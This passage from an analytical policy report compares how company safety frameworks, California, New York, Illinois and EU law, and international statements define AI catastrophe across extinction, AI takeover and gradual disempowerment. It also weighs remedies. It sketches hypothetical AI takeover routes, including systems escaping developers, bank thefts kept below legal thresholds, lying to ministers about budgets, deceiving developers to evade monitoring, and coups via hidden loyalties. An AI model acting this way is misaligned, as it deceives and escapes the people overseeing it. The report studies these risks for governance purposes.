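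Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes Pachocki, who published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors see where the company stood, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz also quotes someone at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power. Companies keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers, so a limit on computing power alone would miss much of the progress.

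Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that companies should avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit that any complete scheme would have to address.

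Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. A limit on loss alone would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted, and companies might respond by putting more effort into it. Reinforcement learning matters for control because it helps turn a text predictor into a system that carries out tasks, and MIRI's argument for extinction depends on AI systems that pursue goals persistently.

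Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would still allow. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of AI capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. By this estimate, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and it could achieve even less if companies shifted their effort to reinforcement learning. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to the leading companies' private models.

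Even a perfect measure of intelligence would not fix the main gap for gradual disempowerment, because employers and governments can stop needing people without superintelligence. AI that is about as good as a competent official, and much cheaper, is enough. The government in the example could have lost its independence to AI systems that never exceeded human ability.

### The frameworks and the three outcomes

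| Framework or proposal | Extinction | Permanent loss of control through AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Included as an existential threat; no threshold of its own | Included; the threshold for high-stakes settings looks for sabotage that could make a later catastrophe more likely | Possibly a catastrophe in the plain meaning, but no threshold targets it |
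| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Included with all harm above thousands of deaths | Partly, through self-improvement and the research categories | Outside the definition of severe harm unless it also causes deaths, injuries or large losses |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Included with all severe harm | Addressed as loss of control over a model, in exploratory tiers | Only where it involves harmful manipulation |
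| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Included with all severe harm | Addressed through reviews of models that might resist their operators | Only where it involves harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI, proposed capability limits | Not the stated aim, though slower progress might reduce the risk | The main concern, together with aligned AI that people can't control | Part of the stated aim, but AI at human level could still cause it |

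## What laws and international statements count as catastrophe

The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework match a definition that California enacted in September 2025 and that New York and Illinois have since copied. The European Union's definition is broader and contains no numbers. International texts mention disempowerment more explicitly than the state or EU definitions do, but none is legally binding.

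### California's definition

California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Under the act, a foreseeable and material risk is catastrophic if it meets three conditions.

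- Harm. The developer's model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.
- A single incident. All of that harm would arise from one incident.
- Conduct. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

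The definition leaves out lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could easily have found elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as a loss of property.

### What "single incident" does

If someone used a frontier model to design a virus that killed all 8.3 billion people, it would legally be the same kind of event as an attack that killed 51, because both exceed the threshold of 50.

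A slow extinction might not count as a catastrophe under California's definition. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robots win legal rights, solar panels replace farms, and people starve. If the robots stayed within the law, nobody would have used a weapon or committed murder, and no single incident would have caused the deaths.

Whether an AI takeover without bloodshed counts as a catastrophe depends on how much property people lose at once, because AI systems that escape their developer already meet the condition on conduct. If the systems permanently locked the owners of a national power grid out of it, the owners would lose far more than $1 billion in one incident, so the takeover would count.

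If the AI systems stole $200 million from each of ten banks over a year and spent the $2 billion on gaining influence, each theft would be too small to count on its own. A court might treat ten thefts with one purpose as one incident, but the Act doesn't define "incident". If the systems instead gained power by selling people things they wanted, as Carlsmith thought possible, nobody would have lost any property.

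An earlier draft of the bill would have covered the bank thefts. In July 2025, it applied to harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. By September, only "a single incident" remained. The committee's September analysis mentions "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, but doesn't explain this one separately. Over the same two months, the required number of victims fell from 100 to 50. The threshold therefore became easier to reach for a sudden disaster but harder for a drawn-out one.

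Gradual disempowerment meets none of the three conditions. The AI systems obey their owners and commit no crimes, there is no incident, and people may get richer. Restoring the deleted words wouldn't change this, because a "course of conduct" would still have to involve one of the listed acts and cause countable harm. If the federal government lawfully replaced its own officials with AI, the exclusion for its lawful activity would also apply.

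A human takeover could also fall outside the definition. If a small group used obedient AI systems to seize power without violence, the group would be supervising those systems closely, and the systems would not be evading anyone's control.

### What developers have to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In the July draft, financial or property damage was enough.

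Developers must report one kind of event even if it has harmed nobody: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the closest the Act comes to an early warning of an AI takeover.

But the model has to deceive its developer. In the earlier example of a country that runs on AI, the systems kept their position by giving ministers false budget figures. Those ministers were users, so the developer might have had nothing to report. Even if the systems had also deceived the developer, the deception would have been reportable only if it raised the risk of a catastrophe as the Act defines it, and that definition doesn't cover a quiet loss of control over one country's budget.

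### Why lawmakers chose harm they could count

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but insisted that any California rules be "based on empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended focusing on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

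The committee used this idea to justify the list of conduct. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen. Likewise, a large cyberattack used to need a skilled computer scientist.

The committee also worried about acting on limited evidence. It quoted the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that early measures might prove useless and that waiting might leave society unprepared. SB 53 is a compromise that makes companies explain how they manage catastrophic risk but doesn't set a standard their models must meet.

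The definition leaves out slower harms that the committee discussed in its analysis. The committee noted that a few companies dominate the market, quoted a warning that people in control of powerful AI could use it to suppress dissent, and called the possible effects on jobs, inequality and democracy "profound".

The definition includes evading control but omits job losses, even though the committee listed workers losing their jobs among the harms already happening and described loss of control as less established. Lack of evidence therefore can't fully explain the omission. Marginal risk can't explain it either, since no earlier technology could do most of a government's work.

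A better explanation is that a court can connect a billion-dollar theft or a released virus to a particular model, while a loss of democratic influence has many causes. A Brookings commentary praises the catastrophic risk standard for turning an abstract debate into a duty that regulators and courts can assess. Business groups wanted even more precision. They complained that "specific and substantial danger" in the whistleblower rules was too subjective, and asked for a "brightline threshold".

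This reasoning supports some countable threshold, but not the "single incident" requirement, because investigators can count ten thefts as easily as one.

### New York gave up a broader definition

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form is much closer to California's law than the version the legislature first passed. The original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm didn't have to come from a single incident, so the ten bank thefts could have counted together.

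It also covered more kinds of conduct. Besides weapons, it covered anything a model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. AI systems that gained power through bribery might have qualified if they also did enough damage. It also prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

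Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the ban on deployment. They also adopted California's definition almost word for word, including the phrase "single incident", as shown in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026).

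The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still differs from California's law in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. California's legislature also named loss of control among its reasons for acting, while New York's findings refer only to "catastrophic risks" in general.

The states also review their laws differently. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the law, including its definition of catastrophe.

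Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. All three states will then treat a slow catastrophe the same way.

California may still go further. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that SB 53 should not be the state's last law on advanced AI. It recommends better ways of assessing models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September to make recommendations on kill switches, mandatory independent checks and wider incident reporting. A kill switch could help people keep control of a model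 before anyone was hurt. But a developer with a kill switch could still decide that there was no catastrophic risk in a government becoming unable to work without AI.

### Europe's "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose AI models. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm need not come from one incident.

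The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the copy of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*. A small chance of extinction could therefore weigh heavily in a European assessment, though the Act doesn't specify how heavily.

*Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, negative effects on democratic processes, problems in controlling models, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Another example is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". None of the examples refers to the whole of humanity, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

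Slow harm to society seems to fit this definition. If citizens lose their influence over the state, that is a negative effect on democratic processes, however long it takes. Under one principle in the companion code of practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, companies should take current adoption rates into account when they identify systemic risks. This helps cover gradual disempowerment, which depends at least as much on how fast employers and governments adopt AI as on how capable the models are.

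But under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting take to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose a ministry replaces its staff with the best model available. The risk to democratic control arguably comes from that model's advanced capabilities. Three years later, a cheap older model can do the same work, and hundreds of ministries buy it. The danger to democracy is now greater, but it may no longer count as a systemic risk because it is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

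The code of practice is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that companies that follow it must always assess. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists them as loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Early drafts also named the infringement of fundamental rights.

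The code uses "loss of control" only to mean losing control of a model, so an obedient model that makes officials unnecessary doesn't qualify. Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to society as a whole, so a company could decide to assess gradual disempowerment. It would then have to define its own levels of risk and decide which were acceptable.

### Three international texts

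The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a definition of loss of control that depends on how hard the loss would be to reverse. The report has no legal force, but lawmakers draw on the series, as California's committee did.

The same event can count as loss of control under one definition and not under another. If a model copies itself to an outside server and staff delete the copy that afternoon, its developer has briefly lost control under the European code's definition. Under California's law, it would also matter whether the copy could have caused mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The international report's definition would exclude this case because staff regained control so easily. It would include a model that had spread to millions of computers from which no one could remove it, even if no one had been hurt yet.

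The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, lists disempowerment and extinction separately. Its preamble describes concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", through losses of freedom, dignity and control, to "even potential human extinction". Someone who expects people to lose power but survive can therefore sign it without overstating their view, which was harder with the one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

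The list doesn't say whether disempowerment would be permanent or extend beyond the economy. The demand that follows is clearer and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Both conditions apply before any harm occurs, so they don't require a count of victims. But the prohibition would allow human-level AI, which is enough for gradual disempowerment.

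Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. According to The Next Web, it includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no common risk limits. The signatories can therefore still disagree about which outcomes are catastrophic.

### Could a threshold cover disempowerment?

Stix and colleagues name three legal texts that deal with loss of control: SB 53, the European code, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The Senate bill comes closest to covering disempowerment. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. But it still requires an "incident", a term that poorly describes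 disempowerment that may take twenty years.

A smaller reform would restore the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" to the state laws. They would then cover a takeover that AI systems carried out through many small crimes, but not gradual disempowerment.

The objection to going further is that nobody can measure lost influence or enforce a limit on it. A government can count 50 deaths, but it has no unit for a parliament's control over its budget. It also isn't clear whom a regulator would fine, because the developer doesn't decide how many officials a ministry keeps, and each employer that replaces staff with AI contributes only a little to the loss.

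Supporters of a broader threshold have a good reply to the objection that it would be hard to measure. Lawmakers already accept standards that can't be quantified. Europe's definition refers to society as a whole, and California expects developers to recognize a "materially increased" risk. The existing numbers are also somewhat arbitrary, as the change from 100 victims to 50 shows. And because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, with fines of up to $1 million, a vague category would do less damage there than in a law that bans products.

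A regulator could also measure whether people can take back control, rather than how much influence they have. A law might require a report whenever a public body lost the ability to do its essential work for 30 days without AI. Auditors could test this, as they already test whether hospitals can cope with a power cut. The test would miss officials who could do the work themselves but approve whatever the AI proposes.

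The reply is less convincing about enforcement. A duty like this would fall mainly on governments, because they decide how much of their work to hand over to AI. A government that found AI convenient would be enforcing the rule against itself. Courts and opposition parties could help, as long as they hadn't come to depend on the same systems.

| Text | Extinction | AI takeover with survivors | Gradual disempowerment |
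|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | Counts if it is sudden and involves the listed conduct; a slow extinction might not | Counts if one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage or loss of property | Does not count |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | Does not count, but yearly reports may recommend changes |
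| New York's original RAISE Act, since replaced | Counts if it involves a weapon or a crime by AI | Counts if crimes by AI add up to enough harm | Does not count |
| EU AI Act | Fits the definition, though the preamble never mentions it | Fits; the preamble mentions control problems | Arguably fits while the risk is specific to the most advanced models |
| EU code of practice | Only as a result of the named risks | Begins as loss of control over a model | Only through manipulation, or if a company identifies the risk itself |
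| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not part of the definition of loss of control | Counts if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Mostly a separate topic |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Named | Named as a loss of control | Disempowerment named, but AI at human level stays legal |
| Paris Call | No common limit | No common limit | No common limit |

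## Whether the choice of category changes what should be done

The gaps in these laws and company frameworks matter in practice only if the outcomes they leave out call for different measures. If the same work prevented extinction, AI takeover and gradual disempowerment, a law that named just one of them would do little harm.

### When the death toll makes no difference

Greenblatt thinks people can mostly ignore the number of deaths from a takeover when they decide what to work on. In his notes for Redwood Research, he writes that moderate disagreements about that number "probably shouldn't alter your actions much". He counts as moderate the gap between expecting a takeover to kill 25 percent of people and expecting it to kill 90 percent, or between a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of extinction.

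His reason is that a takeover with few deaths would still disempower humanity and would probably make the long-run future much worse. People who disagree about how many a takeover would kill can therefore support the same work. If alignment research halves the chance of a takeover, it halves the chance of dying in one and also the chance of living under one.

This works for anyone who already sees survival without power as a great loss. Someone who cares only about the lives of people now alive may need to know what share of people a takeover would kill. With 8.3 billion people alive, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point saves about 21 million lives in expectation if a takeover kills 25 percent of people, and about 75 million if it kills 90 percent. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development would achieve this reduction but delay medical advances that could have saved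 40 million people. The pause would then save more lives than it loses only at the higher death rate. Someone who also counts disempowerment as a loss could support the pause at either rate.

Some measures also save lives without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt notes that it may be possible to reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if AI systems eventually succeed. For example, stockpiles of masks and vaccines might save a billion people from a pandemic started by a rogue AI, and another AI system might still take over ten years later. Anyone who counts deaths should value the stockpiles highly, while someone who counts only permanent loss of control should value them mainly for the extra time before the takeover.

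Greenblatt's claim is only about AI takeover. It doesn't cover outcomes in which the AI systems are obedient, and the choice of category matters most in those outcomes.

### Remedies for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient" to stop gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. They propose four kinds of work.

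The first is to track human influence. Economists usually divide national income between labour and capital, and Kulveit and colleagues want them to measure AI's share separately. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how much popular culture people still create. The complexity of new laws could indicate whether citizens can still understand them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that forecasting methods or long-term studies might then detect disempowerment before its worst effects.

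This tracking has to continue after an AI system's release. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A developer could test every answer before launch, find none dangerous, and still miss the influence that builds up over months.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to limit AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI systems from owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue could subsidize human participation in important fields. But all of these measures sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and the more they sacrifice, the more a company gains by evading them. A country that adopts them alone might keep its own people in charge while the most powerful economies belong to countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to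 be mostly stopgaps.

A third approach strengthens people's influence directly, for instance through faster and more representative democratic processes, or AI delegates that argue for the people they represent. Conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy, could help voters foresee the policy's effects. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that giving people more say is enough, because a direct democracy might be more vulnerable if AI had already changed the culture for the worse.

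Their fourth proposal is basic research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. They admit that they lack a compelling picture of such a society.

A remedy in one area can also cause trouble in another. A state that pays people an income, for instance, gains economic leverage over everyone who depends on that income. If the state protects people from harmful AI-made culture, officials gain power over what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. It is a good reason to judge these remedies together, though it doesn't show that people would be better off without the income.

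Technical researchers can work on this problem too. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes giving AI systems the goal of increasing human power, defined as people's capability to attain a wide variety of goals. The measure accounts for how power is distributed between people and over time. The paper finds that this goal gives an AI system many desirable incentives, such as sharing what it knows about human behaviour, and some that may be less desirable. It doesn't examine people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of politics.

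Sharma and colleagues suggest training chatbots on how users fare in the long run instead of how satisfied they are at the time. They also suggest that chatbots could check in with users periodically, as people do in relationships.

### Recalculating Christiano's estimates

Christiano's 2023 estimates can show how the choice of category affects priorities. He put the chance of most people dying at 20 percent and the chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future at 46 percent. In the table, each of three risks is halved in turn while the other two stay the same.

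| Risk that falls by half | Most people die | Irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 46% |
| AI takeover, from 22% to 11% | 14.5% | 35% |
| Mass death without a takeover, from 9% to 4.5% | 15.5% | 41.5% |
| Other irreversible mistakes, from 15% to 7.5% | 20% | 38.5% |

Halving takeover risk helps most in both columns, which supports Greenblatt, but the second priority depends on what is counted. Someone who counts deaths should put preventing wars and terrorism second and has no reason, on these figures, to work on permanent dystopias or unwise commitments. For irreversible loss, the dystopias and commitments should come second, because halving that risk removes 7.5 points, compared with 4.5 for halving the risk of wars and terrorism.

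The figures are rough, and the calculation makes several assumptions.

- Takeovers stay as deadly as before, so half as many takeovers cause half as many of these disasters.
- The three risks don't overlap, and every mass death without a takeover is also an irreversible loss.
- Any future that escapes one risk turns out well.
- Each risk is equally hard to halve.

The assumption that rescued futures turn out well is too generous, since a war could still destroy a world that avoids a takeover. If the rescued futures instead face the other two risks at the rates Christiano's figures imply, halving the risk of takeover lowers the chance of irreversible loss to about 38 percent instead of 35. Halving the risk of other irreversible mistakes raises the chance of mass death from 20 to about 22 percent, because some of the worlds that avoid a permanent dystopia then suffer a war or a takeover. The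 order in both columns stays the same, although takeover and other mass deaths almost tie in the deaths column.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters more. If halving the risk of takeover cost twice as much as halving either of the other risks, it would no longer be the best value in either column. Christiano's own guesses suggest that work against takeover achieves a lot. In the discussion under his figures, he put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that people build at about 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid it, and at 15 percent with the efforts he expected. The difference reflects all the work together, and the next million dollars might achieve much less.

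Two commenters disagreed about whether people could do much about irreversible mistakes other than AI takeover. One thought working to prevent them could be a great opportunity, because the risk was roughly as large as that of takeover and hardly anyone was addressing it. The other expected the risk to be considerably harder to influence, because these mistakes would come later, when superhuman AI systems were already doing a huge amount of work.

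### What each measure protects against

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that different routes to catastrophe may require different safeguards, and that we can infer little about overall risk from blocking one route until someone has checked the others. The main proposals differ a good deal in which routes they block.

Alignment research mainly addresses AI takeover, including any extinction that would follow. It does much less to prevent gradual disempowerment and could even speed it up. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials, if people can control them, wouldn't take bribes, build up their own power or defy orders out of conviction. These traits would make them attractive to governments. Obedient AI systems could also help a dictator, unless their developers had trained them to refuse.

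Weapons safeguards, such as training models to refuse to help make a pathogen, address mass death. They would mostly reduce the 9 percentage points of risk that Christiano assigns to mass death without an AI takeover, though they might also keep a rogue AI from using one method of attack. They do almost nothing to preserve the influence of voters or workers, and a government could enforce them perfectly while replacing its staff with AI.

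A pause could reduce every one of these risks while it lasted, provided it covered human-level AI as well as superintelligence. The same risks would return when it ended unless researchers or governments had used the time to do something useful. Enforcing a pause would take considerable powers to monitor chips and companies. Those powers could also help against terrorism, but whoever held them could abuse them.

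Economic and democratic reforms address gradual disempowerment. If citizens owned shares in AI companies and kept a strong say over the state, they would have some leverage even when nobody needed their work. These reforms wouldn't stop a misaligned superintelligence, which could ignore both shareholder votes and elections. But they might help before such a system exists, if people used their added influence to demand slower development or better safety tests.

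Limits on concentrated power address the risk of human takeover. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. The leaders of an institution could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that everyone else relied on. Or a few senior officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

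Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to oversee these developers more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. An audit for secret loyalties might also reveal goals that nobody intended, so it could help prevent an AI takeover. Buying from several providers would do less to reduce dependence on AI, because a ministry that relies on three companies instead of one may still have no staff who can write a budget.

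### When preventing one takeover helps another

Governments could try to prevent an AI takeover by merging the leading AI developers into one closely guarded project. It wouldn't have to race its former competitors, and it would have fewer buildings and computers to protect. But it would also put the most powerful AI systems in the hands of very few people. Davidson and colleagues list concentration, both between AI projects and within the leading ones, as something that makes a coup more likely.

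Suppose that with several competing developers, the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent and the chance of a human takeover is 5 percent, and that merging the developers would change these chances to 14 and 12 percent. Suppose also that an AI takeover kills half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt guesses, and a human takeover kills 5 percent. If only one of the two can happen, the merger lowers the expected share of people killed from about 10 percent to about 8, but raises the chance that ordinary people lose power from 25 to 26 percent. Someone who wants to minimize deaths should support the merger, and so should someone who wants only to minimize the chance of losing power to AI. Someone who thinks rule by a dictator is as bad as rule by AI should narrowly oppose it.

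These numbers are invented to illustrate a real conflict. Conversely, sharing advanced systems with more stakeholders protects against a coup but gives more people a chance to misuse or steal the systems. A single project could reduce the conflict if courts, legislators and independent auditors could see how its leaders used the AI, but they would have to get that access before the leaders were strong enough to refuse it.

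A comment under *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, suggests that the two aims conflict less than this. Someone who attempted a coup with AI would have to trust the AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control them. The attempt would therefore make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. If so, measures against coups would also lower the risk of an AI takeover. The commenter grants that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment was working, because the AI systems would have handed power to the person who told them to seize it.

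### What leaders of the field would fund

The 59 leaders who answered the Summit on Existential Security's survey in February 2026 also rated whether areas of work should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover got the highest mean score, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted it to get more or much more. Work on making a surviving civilization's future better scored +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

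The average for misaligned AI combines two groups that leaned in opposite directions. People who expected that AI could do over 90 percent of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned takeover, while those who expected this later leaned substantially towards spending less. This makes sense if people who think little time is left would rather concentrate on the most immediate danger.

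The scores don't show that leaders consider a human takeover worse or more likely than an AI takeover, because someone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the greater danger might still give the next million dollars to the problem that fewer people are working on. One person who polled summit attendees guessed that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times the resources that extreme concentrations of human power do. In that separate poll, 16 people ranked concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second as an area for a highly capable person to work in, but the sample was small and probably made up of people who were keen to respond, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

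The question was also ambiguous. One critic said that some respondents might have wanted more money for everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to subtract from one area to add to another. Someone who assumed a fixed budget and wanted to spend more on human takeover could give misaligned AI a zero or a −1 without disagreeing with other respondents about either risk. The same critic's complaint about the memos also applies here, because several widely read memos had promoted work on human takeover. An organizer replied that attendees had voted those memos up themselves.

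Respondents' comments give some practical reasons for the shift. One expected national security agencies to deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism in the near term, but saw the same agencies as a likely source of authoritarian rule. Another thought politicians and the public would find human takeover easier to understand. A third wanted much more work on slowing or pausing AI and thought it deserved its own category.

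Asked to choose up to three kinds of work that needed significantly more resources, respondents favoured advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. Readers can't tell from a vote for policy work which outcome the respondent had in mind, because a law could limit dangerous models, a president's control over them, or both.

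### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for "a broad portfolio of defenses" that doesn't rely mainly on any one of them. They treat alignment as only one part of this portfolio and call resilience the most neglected part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping those models away from people who would misuse them.

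Kapoor and Narayanan had made the argument in more detail in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When the internet let malicious programs spread around the world, companies paid people to report security flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at repairing it. Governments didn't ban computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free to download for years, and defenders benefit more from them because they have better access to their own systems.

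Kapoor and Narayanan want the same kind of investment for hospitals, schools and power grids, many of which have few defences. For biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker with good instructions still needs supplies and practical skill. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider restrictions on access brittle because one technical breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could make the restrictions ineffective. Enforcing them effectively might require governments to license every advanced model and control what researchers publish. A policy meant to prevent mass death could therefore make a human takeover easier. Resilience mostly avoids this conflict, but its weakness is that it depends on many agencies, companies and local bodies doing their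 part. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this, and suggest that this is one reason restrictions on a few AI companies look so tempting.

The case for resilience is strongest against terrorism, accidents and failed takeover attempts, because people can recover from them. Resilience could also make an AI takeover harder by adding defences that a rogue system must overcome. But a superintelligence could look for gaps in those defences, and people could not recover from a permanent loss of control. Those who expect that kind of AI have reason to treat resilience as a supplement to alignment or a pause.

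How much resilience helps against gradual disempowerment depends on what people make resilient. Caution about adopting AI keeps people in charge for longer. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, organizations in safety-critical fields have adopted AI decades after its invention, partly because it is hard to test for every situation. One tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

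Some obstacles to AI are therefore also protections. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of resistance that hinders progress. Such a ban may well leave people paying more for a lawyer, but it also keeps human lawyers in practice, and a society that wants to overrule its AI systems will need people who understand the law. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI to defend against hackers becomes safer from attack, but it also becomes more dependent on AI unless its staff regularly practise running it without AI.
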